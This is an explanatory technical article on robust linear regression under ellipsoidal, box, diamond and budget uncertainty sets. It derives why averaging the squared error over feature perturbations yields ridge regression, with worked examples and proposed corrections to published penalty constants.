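# When robust linear regression under ellipsoidal, box, diamond and budget uncertainty reduces to ridge regression

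## What are ridge regression, an uncertainty set and a robust fit?

Linear regression predicts an outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure, as a weighted sum of features, such as age and body weight. Ridge regression chooses the weights using a penalty that grows with their squared size. Robust regression here means choosing the weights while allowing for errors of limited size in the recorded features. In some cases the two methods give the same weights.

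Whether a robust fit reduces to ridge regression depends on how it allows for errors in the features. In *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, Bertsimas and Ma (2023) showed that four standard descriptions of the possible errors (ellipsoidal, box, diamond and budget) all lead to ridge regression when the squared error is averaged over all the possible errors. The older, more common kind of robust regression fits against the single worst error, and there only the ellipsoidal description leads to ridge solutions.

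### Least squares and ridge regression

Suppose there are n samples and k features. The matrix X has a row for each sample and a column for each feature, y is the list of n outcomes, and β is the list of k coefficients (the weights). The predictions are Xβ, and the residuals r = y − Xβ are what the predictions miss. Ordinary least squares picks the β that minimises the sum of squared residuals, ‖y − Xβ‖₂². Setting the derivative to zero gives Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = 0, and solving for β gives the formula that Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives at the start of his treatment:

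β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The inverse exists only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, which rules out any dataset with more features than samples. When two features are nearly identical, the inverse may exist, but the data barely determine how to split the weight between them, so a small change in y can shift both coefficients a lot.

The eigenvalues of XᵀX determine how sensitive least squares is to noise. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the squared error along one direction in the space of coefficients, and least squares divides the component of Xᵀy in that direction by it. When an eigenvalue is tiny, the squared error is nearly flat along its direction, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a small disturbance of the data can then shift the minimum substantially. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, for example,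 least squares multiplies any noise in Xᵀy along the second direction by 100.

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, minimises

‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₂²

where ‖β‖₂² is the sum of squared coefficients and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The same calculus as before gives

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

with I the identity matrix. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the inverse always exists. In the example above, λ = 1 cuts the multiplier along the flat direction from 100 to about 0.99 and hardly touches the other one, which goes from 0.01 to 0.0099. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows without limit the coefficients shrink to zero. The fits in between make up the solution path.

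Ridge regression leaves a larger residual than least squares and gives a biased estimate. Ding sets out the usual statistical case for accepting this. If the noise in y is uncorrelated and of equal variance, the mean squared error of the coefficients falls as λ first rises from zero, so some positive λ always gives a lower error than least squares. The best λ depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown. This argument takes X as exact, whereas the robust argument for ridge regression puts the error in X.

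Ridge regression is sensitive to the units of the features. A feature measured in metres needs a coefficient a thousand times larger than the same feature in millimetres, so the penalty on it is larger. The usual remedy is to standardise the features first. Centring the features and the outcome also removes the need for an intercept. The descriptions of error below depend on units too, because they treat an error of 0.1 the same in every column.

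### Errors in the features and the four uncertainty sets

Feature tables contain mistakes, such as the incorrect vital readings from hospital stays and manual errors in temperature records that Bertsimas and Ma mention. A perturbation matrix Δ, with the same n-by-k shape as X, represents these mistakes, so the features become X + Δ. The analyst does not know Δ but can state which matrices the fit has to allow for. These matrices form the uncertainty set, and a number ρ fixes its size.

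The four sets are easiest to picture with one sample and two features, because Δ then has two entries and is a point in the plane.

- **Ellipsoidal:** the square root of the sum of squared entries is at most ρ. In the plane this is a disc of radius ρ.
- **Box:** every entry is at most ρ in size. This is a square with sides of length 2ρ, parallel to the axes.
- **Diamond:** the absolute values of the entries add up to at most ρ. This is a square standing on one corner, with its four tips on the axes at distance ρ from the centre.
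- **Budget:** the absolute values add up to at most ρ, and in addition no entry exceeds a cap Γ. For a cap between ρ/2 and ρ, this is the diamond with its tips sliced off, an octagon.

The budget set is a family of sets that ranges from the diamond to the box. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a structural engineering paper that uses the same four shapes, describes it by how many entries can be at their limit at once, which is ρ/Γ in the present notation. If ρ/Γ is 1, the cap on each entry has no effect and the set is the diamond. Once it reaches nk, the total number of entries, the limit on the sum has no effect and the set is a box of half-width Γ.

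The name "ellipsoidal" is slightly misleading for the first set, which is a ball. In much of robust optimisation, the word also covers stretched and tilted shapes. For instance, *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) builds its ellipsoid from the estimated mean and covariance of the data, so the set reaches further in directions where the data vary more. The ball is the special case with its centre at zero and the identity matrix as covariance, which amounts to assuming that no feature is noisier than another. A stretched ellipsoid would not in general lead to the plain ridge penalty, which weights every coefficient equally.

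The same ρ allows very different amounts of error in different sets. The diamond lies inside the ball, and the ball lies inside the box. In two dimensions their areas are 2ρ², about 3.14ρ² and 4ρ², but the gap grows quickly with the number of dimensions, nk. By the volume formulas that Bertsimas and Ma use, the diamond fills 1/(nk)! of the box, which is already 1/720 with three samples and two features. The box is so large because it lets every entry reach its limit at the same time, and for that reason *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* calls solutions based on the box over-conservative in general.

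### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For β = (3, 4), these norms are 3 + 4 = 7, √(9 + 16) = 5 and 4. The box, ellipsoidal and diamond sets consist of the matrices whose norm over all the entries is at most ρ, using the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms respectively.

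Each norm has a partner, its dual norm, which answers a practical question about prediction. Take one sample and shift its features by δ. The prediction then moves by δᵀβ. If δ has size at most one, how far can the prediction move? Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, define the dual norm of β as exactly this maximum, the largest value of δᵀβ/‖δ‖. The answer depends on how one measures the size of δ:

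| Limit on δ | Most damaging δ for β = (3, 4) | Change in the prediction | Norm of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry at most 1 (box) | (1, 1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | ℓ1 |
| Length at most 1 (ellipsoidal) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | ℓ2 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 (diamond) | (0, 1) | 4 | ℓ∞ |
| Sum at most 1, each entry at most 0.8 (budget) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8 | none of the three |

Under the box limit, the best attack changes both features as much as allowed. Under the diamond limit, it puts the entire change on the feature with the larger coefficient. The cap in the budget set prevents it from doing this. These attacks illustrate that the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. (In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1.) The ridge penalty also uses the ℓ2 norm, which suggests that the ellipsoidal set will behave differently from the others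 in the worst case.

### The worst-case fit and the averaged fit

Perturbing the features by Δ changes the residuals to y − (X + Δ)β = r − Δβ. There are two natural ways to turn an uncertainty set U into a rule for choosing β.

The worst-case fit is the β that minimises

max over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂

The averaged fit is the β that minimises

mean over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂²

where the mean treats every Δ in the set as equally likely. Bertsimas and Ma write an integral over the set in place of a mean, but dividing by the volume of the set does not change which β is best.

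Only one of the two formulas squares the length of the residual vector. Squaring doesn't change the worst-case fit, because the same Δ maximises both the length and its square, and the same β minimises both worst cases. It does matter for the average, because the mean of the squares is not the square of the mean, and the exact ridge result depends on the square.

The worst-case problem is the older of the two. *Geometrically robust least squares through manifold optimization* (2025) cites a 1997 version by El Ghaoui and Lebret. It also points out that total least squares, the classical method for noisy features, can be sensitive to errors in the data. This is because total least squares looks for the matrix Δ that makes the fit look best, whereas the worst-case fit has to cope with the Δ that makes it look worst. Bertsimas and Copenhaver call total least squares an optimistic view of the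 uncertainty. They also distinguish the worst-case approach from robust statistics, which mostly deals with outliers by replacing the squared error with another loss function.

Bertsimas and Ma motivate averaging as a way to avoid over-protecting against extreme perturbations. That is a reasonable aim, but unlike the worst-case fit, the averaged fit requires an assumption about how likely each perturbation is. It also gives no guarantee for any particular Δ.

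Averaging over any of the four sets gives the ridge objective, because positive and negative errors cancel and only squared terms remain. The shape of the set affects only λ. In the worst case, the shape also determines the form of the objective. For the ellipsoidal set, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst-case error is ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂. This is square-root ridge, in which neither length is squared, and its solutions lie on the ridge solution path. For the box and the diamond, they show that a residual length plus a penalty can bound the worst-case error from above or below but cannot equal it.

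A fifth uncertainty set limits the length of each column of Δ separately, so each feature has its own allowance for error. The worst case is then the residual length plus a weighted ℓ1 penalty (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). This is close to the lasso, a method known for setting some coefficients to exactly zero, which ridge regression does not normally do.

### A running example

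A small example with three samples and two features allows a numerical comparison. The coefficients are β = (3, 4) and the residuals are r = (1, −2, 2). Before any perturbation, the squared error is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the length of the residual vector is 3. The example uses ρ = 0.1, with a cap of Γ = 0.08 for the budget set. The perturbed residuals r − Δβ depend only on r, β and Δ, so X and y don't need to be specified. The example evaluates the two kinds of error at this β, which may not be the best fit under either rule.

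If the first feature of the first sample has an error of 0.1 and the other five entries of Δ are zero, the first prediction rises by 0.3, its residual drops from 1 to 0.7, and the squared error falls to 8.49. An error of −0.1 instead raises the residual to 1.3 and the squared error to 9.69. If these two matrices were the whole uncertainty set, the worst-case squared error would be 9.69 and the average 9.09.

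Both matrices lie on the boundary of the ellipsoidal, box and diamond sets. Neither belongs to the budget set, because 0.1 exceeds the cap. A matrix with 0.1 in all six places belongs only to the box. It is outside the diamond because its entries add up to 0.6, and outside the ellipsoidal set because the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.245.

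## Why does averaging over a set of perturbations give ridge regression?

When positive and negative errors cancel, the part of the squared error that is linear in Δ averages to zero. The quadratic part remains, and for some sets, including the four above, it averages to a multiple of ‖β‖₂², the ridge penalty.

### Averaging the squared error

The perturbed residuals are r − Δβ, and multiplying out their squared length gives three terms:

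‖r − Δβ‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² − 2rᵀΔβ + βᵀΔᵀΔβ

The term ‖r‖₂² does not contain Δ, so averaging does not change it. The cross term −2rᵀΔβ averages to −2rᵀMβ, where M is the mean of Δ, and this is zero if M is zero. The last term is the squared length of Δβ, the vector of changes in the predictions, so it is never negative.

In the running example, an error of ±0.1 in one entry raised the average squared error from 9 to 9.09. The cross term is −0.6 for one sign and +0.6 for the other, so it averages to zero. The last term is 0.09 for both signs, which accounts for the whole increase.

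*Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2004) explains why this extra term penalises large coefficients. When the features vary, larger coefficients make the predictions vary more, which raises the average squared error. Minimising the average therefore means balancing a small residual against small coefficients.

### The general identity

The same calculation works when the errors are not centred on zero. The mean square of any varying quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The residual of sample i has as its mean the i-th entry of y − (X + M)β, and its variance is βᵀCᵢβ, where Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the errors in row i. Adding up the samples gives

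mean of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂² = ‖y − (X + M)β‖₂² + βᵀCβ

where C is the sum of the Cᵢ, or equivalently the mean of (Δ − M)ᵀ(Δ − M). It has k rows and k columns. Each diagonal entry is the total variance of the errors in one feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the total covariance between the errors in two features of the same sample.

The average equals the ridge objective for every dataset exactly when M = 0 and C = λI. If M were not zero, some outcomes y would give a non-zero extra term −2yᵀMβ, which the ridge objective lacks. Once M is zero, βᵀCβ has to equal λ‖β‖₂² for every β, which forces C to be λI. The penalty strength λ is then the total error variance in any one column. (For one particular X and y, other sets can produce the ridge objective by coincidence.)

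Nothing about the set matters to the averaged fit except M and C. Take one sample and two features, and compare these four descriptions of the error:

- a uniform draw from the square with half-width ρ;
- a uniform draw from the disc with radius about 1.155ρ;
- a Gaussian error with variance ρ²/3 in each feature, which has no upper limit at all;
- one of the four points (±0.577ρ, ±0.577ρ), each equally likely.

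All four have M = 0 and C = (ρ²/3)I, so they give the same averaged fit on any data. The corners of the square, which stick out well beyond the disc, affect this fit only through M and C, though they would matter a great deal to a worst-case fit.

This simplification depends on squaring the error. The mean of the unsquared length ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ depends on the whole distribution of Δ. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe minimising it as a convex problem that is usually intractable because the mean is hard to evaluate.

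Covariances between errors in different samples do not affect the identity either, because they do not appear in C. The samples can also differ in noise level. Even if one hospital's records have errors ten times as large as another's, the averaged fit is still plain ridge regression as long as every feature has the same total error variance and errors in different features are uncorrelated. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because the fit gives the unreliable records the same weight in the squared error as the reliable ones.

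### Why the four sets qualify

The ellipsoidal, box, diamond and budget sets are defined using only the absolute values of the entries of Δ, and the definitions treat all entries alike. Flipping the sign of one entry or swapping two entries therefore leaves each set unchanged. Neither operation changes volumes, so a uniform draw from the set remains uniform afterwards.

Flipping the sign of an entry negates its mean, so every entry has mean zero and M = 0. Flipping only one of two entries in the same row changes the sign of their product, so the average product is also zero, and so is every off-diagonal entry of C. Swapping entries shows that they all have the same mean square. Each diagonal entry of C is n times that mean square, so C is a multiple of the identity.

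Bertsimas and Ma reach the same conclusion by integrating over each set. For example, they cut the two-dimensional diamond into four triangles whose contributions cancel, then extend the result to more dimensions by induction. They need the integrals to find λ, which differs from set to set, but not to derive the form of the penalty.

For the identity to hold, the entries of Δ must be uncorrelated, but they don't have to be independent. In the diamond, they are uncorrelated but dependent, since if one entry equals ρ, all the others must be zero.

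The argument still works if the set stays the same only when all the signs in one column flip together or two whole columns swap, not when single entries do. It therefore covers the Schatten balls, which Bertsimas and Ma also study. A Schatten norm depends only on a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions), and neither flipping the signs of a column nor swapping columns changes those. Bertsimas and Ma state their result for Schatten balls in the limit of large matrices, but only their formula for λ needs that limit, because the column argument gives a ridge penalty at every size.

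### Three sets that do not give ridge regression

The table shows what happens when a condition fails, using three modifications of the box. It uses the running example, with three samples, β = (3, 4) and r = (1, −2, 2). A uniform error between −a and a has variance a²/3, so the variances for the three samples add up to a².

| Errors allowed in each sample | Penalty βᵀCβ | Squared residuals with X + M | Value of the penalty | Averaged squared error |
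|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features: −0.1 to 0.1 (the box) | 0.01(β₁² + β₂²) | 9 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| First feature: −0.1 to 0.1; second: −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.01β₁² + 0.04β₂² | 9 | 0.73 | 9.73 |
| First feature: 0 to 0.2; second: −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.01(β₁² + β₂²) | 8.67 | 0.25 | 8.92 |
| Both features off by the same t, from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.01(β₁ + β₂)² | 9 | 0.49 | 9.49 |

If the second feature can be off by twice as much as the first, the penalty on its squared coefficient is four times as large, which gives a weighted ridge penalty. Averaging over the set that limits the length of each column of Δ separately also gives a weighted ridge penalty when the limits differ, although the worst case over that set gives a weighted ℓ1 penalty.

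Dividing each feature by the size of its error makes all the errors equally large, so the weighted penalty becomes an ordinary ridge penalty on the new coefficients. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, show that for any invertible C, the averaged fit is an ordinary ridge fit to the features XC^(−1/2), converted back to the original units. Standardising the features before a plain ridge fit therefore amounts to assuming that each feature's error is proportional to its spread in the data.

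The set of perturbations may be off-centre. Suppose a thermometer always reads too low, by between 0 and 0.2 units, so the true temperature is the recorded one plus an error whose mean is 0.1. The averaged fit then adds 0.1 to the temperature column and applies the ridge penalty to the corrected table. In the running example, this correction raises every prediction by 0.3. The residuals become 0.7, −2.3 and 1.7, and their squares sum to 8.67.

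The correction doesn't change the coefficients if the model has an unpenalised intercept and every sample has the same mean error, because the intercept absorbs a constant added to a column. It does matter if, say, only one of several weather stations has the faulty thermometer.

Two features may come from the same instrument, such as a day's mean and maximum temperature. If the thermometer is off by t, the error in each row is (t, t). The set of such errors with |t| ≤ ρ is symmetric about zero, but the prediction moves by t(β₁ + β₂), so averaging adds a multiple of (β₁ + β₂)² to the squared error. At β = (3, 4), the penalty is almost twice that of the box. At β = (3, −4), it drops to 0.01 because the effects of the two errors nearly cancel, while the box still gives 0.25.

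No change of units fixes this, because C is not invertible. The linked penalty also defeats one of the main purposes of ridge regression. When two features are nearly identical, the data barely determine the difference β₁ − β₂, and the linked penalty is zero in that direction. A fit could therefore give the two features huge coefficients of opposite sign without increasing the penalty.

Bertsimas and Ma define the average as an integral over the set in the plane, which is zero here because the set is a line segment and has no area. Thickening the segment into a tilted rectangle avoids this. Let the error in each row be (t + s, t − s), with t between −ρ and ρ and s between −ε and ε. Each sample then adds (ρ²/3)(β₁ + β₂)² + (ε²/3)(β₁ − β₂)² to the penalty. This is a ridge penalty only if ε = ρ, when the rectangle is a square.

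### Symmetry is the wrong condition

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Bertsimas and Ma call a set symmetric if it contains −Δ whenever it contains Δ. They conclude that averaging gives ridge regression for all the symmetric sets they studied, and show that the equivalence fails for general non-symmetric polytopes (shapes with flat sides). A natural reading is that symmetry makes the result work.

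Symmetry under replacing Δ by −Δ is not enough to give ridge regression. It guarantees M = 0, which removes the cross term. But the product of two entries stays the same when both change sign, so the off-diagonal part of C need not vanish. The diagonal entries of C need not be equal either. The linked set and the box with unequal sides both have this symmetry, and neither gives ridge regression.

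The gap affects two steps of the argument. To show that the products vanish, Bertsimas and Ma flip one coordinate at a time, which their definition of symmetry does not allow. Their general proof then moves the average of ΔᵀΔ, a matrix, in front of βᵀβ as if it were a number. Both steps are valid for the ellipsoidal, box, diamond and budget sets, so these sets still give ridge regression.

The set of perturbations doesn't have to be symmetric either. Suppose there is one sample, and its error is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) or (−0.5, −0.866). These points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and none of their opposites is in the set. But the errors in both features have mean zero and mean square 0.5, and their product averages zero, so the averaged fit is ridge regression with λ = 0.5. Drawing the error uniformly from the whole triangle, which is a non-symmetric polytope,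 also gives ridge regression, with a smaller λ.

Bertsimas and Ma define a sufficient condition, but use it only for the Schatten balls. They call a set isotropic if its centre is zero and its covariance is a multiple of the identity. Applied to all nk entries of Δ at once, isotropy is somewhat stricter than necessary, because it also rules out correlation between errors in different samples.

### Earlier versions of the result

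Bertsimas and Ma present their work as the first attempt to justify ridge regression from this perspective, but the central identity is much older and came from two lines of work.

Practitioners training neural networks had found that adding a little random noise to the inputs, with a fresh draw each time the network processed an example, could improve its performance on new data. Bishop (1995) set out to explain this in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Tikhonov regularisation is the general family of quadratic penalties to which ridge belongs). He assumed that the noise in each input had mean zero and variance η² and was uncorrelated between inputs. Expanding the network's output in powers of the noise, he found that the average error was the ordinary error plus η² times a term containing the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs.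 For small noise and large datasets, the part with second derivatives vanishes at the minimum, leaving a penalty on the squared first derivatives.

This is an approximation for a neural network but exact for a linear model at any noise level, because the linear model's second derivatives are zero and the expansion stops after one term. The first derivative with respect to feature j is βⱼ, so the penalty is ridge, with λ = nη² when the error is a sum over n samples. Bishop credited Webb (1993) with the expansion, and noted a similar analysis by Matsuoka (1992) that mishandled the second-order terms.

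The analyst adds Bishop's noise on purpose, whereas Δ represents errors already in the data. The algebra is the same, but whether the penalty helps prediction depends on where the noise actually occurs. In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) makes many copies of every row, adds independent noise with variance λ/n to each feature of each copy, keeps the original outcome, and runs ordinary least squares on the enlarged table. As the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach the averaged fit, which is ridge regression with penalty λ. Hastie also shows that dropout, which sets feature values to zero at random during training and scales up the rest, gives linear regression a ridge penalty weighted by each feature's sum of squares, so with standardised features it becomes plain ridge.

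The other direction was optimisation. Boyd and Vandenberghe treat the feature matrix as a fixed average plus a random part U with mean zero, and derive the penalty βᵀPβ, where P is the mean of UᵀU. This is the general identity with the mean error already folded into X. They point out that ridge regression is the case of uncorrelated entries with equal variance. (They give that variance as equal to the penalty strength. With n rows the penalty strength is in fact n times the variance.)

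Boyd and Vandenberghe's numerical example is, in effect, a case of linked errors, because a single unknown number u between −1 and 1 drives the whole perturbation. The features are A₀ + uA₁, with 20 rows and 10 columns, where A₀ and A₁ are fixed matrices. A₁ is a tenth the size of A₀, so the features vary by roughly 10%. Code for this example in *Robust approximate fitting* (Vandenberghe, Skaf and colleagues, 2014) uses the resulting penalty, a third of ‖A₁β‖₂², which is a ridge penalty only if A₁ has orthogonal columns of equal length. In the example, least squares has the smallest residual at u = 0 but much larger ones towards u = ±1. The worst-case fit has a larger residual at u = 0, but it barely rises as u moves towards ±1. The averaged fit lies between them.

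In later work on data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the data, Lin and colleagues apply the identity to any random change to the rows. They note that correlated Gaussian noise can produce every penalty of the form βᵀCβ with C positive semidefinite (meaning that the penalty is never negative). Ridge regression is therefore one of many penalized regressions that averaging can produce. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) describes the penalty as typically anisotropic, meaning stronger in some directions than in others.

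Morisset and colleagues also let the outcomes change along with the features. Errors in y that are uncorrelated with those in X add only a constant to the average and do not change the fit. If the two are correlated, perhaps because one faulty instrument recorded both a feature and the outcome, the average gains the term −2βᵀc, where c is the sum over samples of the covariances between the feature errors and the outcome errors. When C is invertible, completing the square shows that the penalty pulls the coefficients towards C⁻¹c instead of towards zero. A non-zero coefficient is then useful even if the feature has no real connection with the outcome, because it cancels part of the shared error.

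## How large is the ridge penalty for each of the four sets?

The penalty strength λ in the averaged fit is the total error variance in one column of Δ. In all four sets, every entry of Δ has mean zero and the same mean square, and a column has n entries, so

λ = n × (mean square of one entry)

For each set, we still need to find the mean square of an entry of Δ when Δ is drawn uniformly from the set. Since Δ has N = nk entries, each draw is a point in N dimensions. The answer is short for three of the sets.

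| Set | Mean square of one entry | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | ρ²/3 | nρ²/3 |
| Ellipsoidal | ρ²/(N + 2) | nρ²/(nk + 2) |
| Diamond | 2ρ²/((N + 1)(N + 2)) | 2nρ²/((nk + 1)(nk + 2)) |

The budget set needs a longer formula. (Some software minimises the mean of the squared residuals instead of their sum. The strength to enter there is λ/n, which is just the mean square of one entry.)

### Box, ellipsoidal and diamond sets

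The box limits each entry separately, so each entry is an independent uniform draw between −ρ and ρ, with mean square ρ²/3.

In the ellipsoidal set the entries share a limit on their sum of squares, so it is easier to work with the whole matrix first. Let t be the distance of Δ from the centre, the square root of its sum of squared entries. Volume in N dimensions grows as the N-th power of the radius, so a fraction (t/ρ)^N of the ball lies within distance t of the centre. Most of a high-dimensional ball is therefore close to its surface. With N = 6, half of the volume lies beyond 0.89ρ, and with N = 10,000, half lies beyond 0.9999ρ. Averaging t² over the ball gives

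∫₀^ρ t² × N t^(N−1)/ρ^N dt = Nρ²/(N + 2)

This is the mean of the sum of all N squared entries, so by symmetry each squared entry has mean ρ²/(N + 2).

For the diamond, fix one entry at t and ask how much room the other N − 1 entries have. Their absolute values can add up to at most ρ − |t|, so they range over a smaller diamond, whose volume is proportional to (ρ − |t|)^(N−1). The mean square of the fixed entry is then

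∫₀^ρ t²(ρ − t)^(N−1) dt ÷ ∫₀^ρ (ρ − t)^(N−1) dt

The numerator is 2ρ^(N+2)/(N(N + 1)(N + 2)) and the denominator is ρ^N/N, which gives the value in the table. Bertsimas and Ma slice the diamond in the same way. Because of the power N − 1, when there are six entries the slice at t = ρ/2 has 1/32 of the volume of the slice at t = 0, so a uniform draw rarely has a large entry.

These three results are cases of one formula. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute values, and the diamond, ellipsoidal and box sets are the balls for p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞. Alonso-Gutiérrez and Bernués (2018), in *The square negative correlation property on $\ell_p^n$-balls*, give a result for every p ≥ 1 from which the mean square of an entry follows:

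ρ² × G(3/p) G(1 + N/p) / [G(1/p) G(1 + (N + 2)/p)]

Here G is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with G(m) = (m − 1)! for whole numbers m. Setting p = 1 gives 2ρ² × N!/(N + 2)!, the diamond's value. Setting p = 2 gives ρ²/(N + 2), and letting p grow without limit gives ρ²/3. Alonso-Gutiérrez and Bernués also show that the mean square is the same along every direction, not just along the axes, which also shows that the averaged penalty is plain ridge for all of these balls.

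Among the Schatten balls, the one for the Schatten 2-norm is the ellipsoidal set itself and so has the λ in the table.

### The budget set

One way to average over the budget set is to start from the diamond and subtract the tips that the cap Γ cuts off.

By symmetry, it is enough to consider matrices with nonnegative entries. The part of the diamond containing these matrices is a simplex with volume ρ^N/N!. The integral of the squared first entry over this simplex is 2ρ^(N+2)/(N+2)!.

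The cap removes every matrix in which some entry exceeds Γ. If entry j equals Γ + u with u > 0, then u and the other entries add up to at most s = ρ − Γ. The removed tip is therefore a smaller copy of the original region, with s in place of ρ, and its volume is s^N/N!. There are N such tips, one for each entry. They do not overlap if Γ ≥ ρ/2, because two entries whose sum is at most ρ cannot both exceed ρ/2.

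What a tip takes away from the integral depends on which entry sticks out:

- In the N − 1 tips where some other entry exceeds the cap, the first entry is an ordinary coordinate of the small region, and each tip removes 2s^(N+2)/(N + 2)!.
- In the tip where the first entry itself exceeds the cap, the integrand is (Γ + u)². That tip removes Γ²s^N/N! + 2Γs^(N+1)/(N + 1)! + 2s^(N+2)/(N + 2)!.

Subtracting all of this from the diamond's integral, dividing by the remaining volume (ρ^N − Ns^N)/N!, and multiplying by n gives, for ρ/2 ≤ Γ ≤ ρ,

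λ = n[2ρ^(N+2) − s^N(2Nρ² + (4 − 2N)ρΓ + (N² + 3N − 2)Γ²)] / [(N + 1)(N + 2)(ρ^N − Ns^N)]

At Γ = ρ, s is zero and the formula becomes the diamond's.

For caps below ρ/2, the tips overlap. Subtracting each tip separately removes the overlaps more than once, so we add back the overlaps of two tips, subtract the overlaps of three, and so on. These corrections are no longer needed once the cap falls to Γ = ρ/N, where the set becomes a box of half-width Γ and λ = nΓ²/3.

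### The running example, averaged

With n = 3 and k = 2, the running example has N = 6. Its averaged squared error is 9 + 25λ, because the unperturbed squared error is 9 and ‖β‖₂² is 25.

| Set | λ | 25λ | Averaged squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.00375 | 0.094 | 9.09 |
| Diamond | 0.00107 | 0.027 | 9.03 |
| Budget, Γ = 0.08 | 0.00107 | 0.027 | 9.03 |

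The diamond and the budget set give the same values to the precision shown. The cap lowers λ by less than a tenth of a percent, because the six tips it cuts off make up only 6 × 0.2⁶ of the diamond's volume, or about one part in 2,600. A lower cap reduces λ more: at Γ = 0.05, the lowest cap the formula covers, λ is 0.00099, about 8% below the diamond's. At Γ = 0.0167, where the set is a box, λ is 0.00028 and the averaged error is 9.007.

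### Corrections to the published constants

Bertsimas and Ma's theorem gives the correct constants for the box and diamond sets, but its constants for the ellipsoidal and budget sets need correcting. Their proof also lists larger expressions for the box and diamond, which are integrals over the set and must be divided by its volume to give λ.

For the ellipsoidal set, the first version of the paper has λ = ρ²/k and the 2024 revision has λ = 1/k. The value ρ²/k is correct for a uniform draw from the surface of the ball, where the squared entries add up to ρ² and each of the k columns gets an equal share on average. Bertsimas and Ma define the set as the solid ball, which also contains smaller errors, so its λ is ρ²/k multiplied by N/(N + 2), where N is the number of entries. This is 25% lower than ρ²/k in the running example but only 0.02% lower with 10,000 entries, because nearly all of a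 high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. For most datasets, ρ²/k is a good approximation.

The revised value 1/k is a more serious mistake because it does not depend on ρ, so a set that allows almost no error would get the same penalty as one that allows huge errors. The mistake seems to come from the appendix, which gives the integral of each column's sum of squares as the volume of the ball divided by k. By symmetry, each column's integral is 1/k of the integral of the sum of all squared entries. That total would equal the volume if the sum were 1 throughout the ball, but when ρ = 1 the sum is 1 only on the surface.

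In the running example, λ = 1/k = 0.5 cannot be right because it would make the averaged squared error 21.5. The worst-case residual length over the same set is ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂ = 3.5, so the squared error, and therefore its average, is at most 12.25.

The budget formula has two errors. Bertsimas and Ma integrate correctly over the set in their appendix, where n is the number of dimensions. But when they divide by the volume to get λ, they leave out the factor that should multiply s^n in the denominator, which is the number of dimensions, N = nk. This hardly matters when Γ is well above ρ/2, because s^N is then tiny. The second error matters more. In the theorem, n is the number of samples, but the formula still uses n for the number of dimensions, both in the exponents and in (n + 1)(n + 2). The two numbers are equal when there is one feature, but with k features and many samples, the printed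 λ is too large by a factor of about k². In the running example, the printed λ is 0.0029 instead of 0.0011.

The budget set becomes the diamond when the cap Γ ≥ ρ and the box when Γ ≤ ρ/N. The paper also reverses these limits. It restricts its formula to caps between 0.71ρ and ρ, and says that lower caps lead back to the diamond and higher ones to the box. Once corrected, the formula works for caps down to ρ/2.

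None of this changes the fact that all four averaged fits are ridge fits. It matters to anyone who wants to compute λ from a stated level of error instead of tuning it, as Bertsimas and Ma recommend based on their experiments.

### What happens in a larger dataset

With six entries, the four values of λ differ by a factor of about nine at most. Real datasets are much larger, so we now keep ρ = 0.1 but use n = 1000 samples and k = 10 features, which gives N = 10,000. If the features are standardised and roughly uncorrelated, each column has a sum of squares of 1000, and the eigenvalues of XᵀX are all close to 1000.

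Ridge regression multiplies the component of the least-squares solution along a direction with eigenvalue d by d/(d + λ). The shrinkage in the last column of the table is the resulting percentage reduction in the coefficients.

| Set | Root mean square of one entry | λ | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.058 | 3.3 | 0.33% |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| Diamond | 0.000014 | 0.0000002 | 0.00000002% |
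| Budget, Γ = 0.08 | 0.000014 | 0.0000002 | 0.00000002% |

The averaged fit is practically the same as ordinary least squares for the diamond and budget sets, and hardly different for the ellipsoidal set. Even the box set has only a modest effect. If the outcome noise has standard deviation 1, the box penalty moves a coefficient of 1 by about 0.003, while each least-squares coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03.

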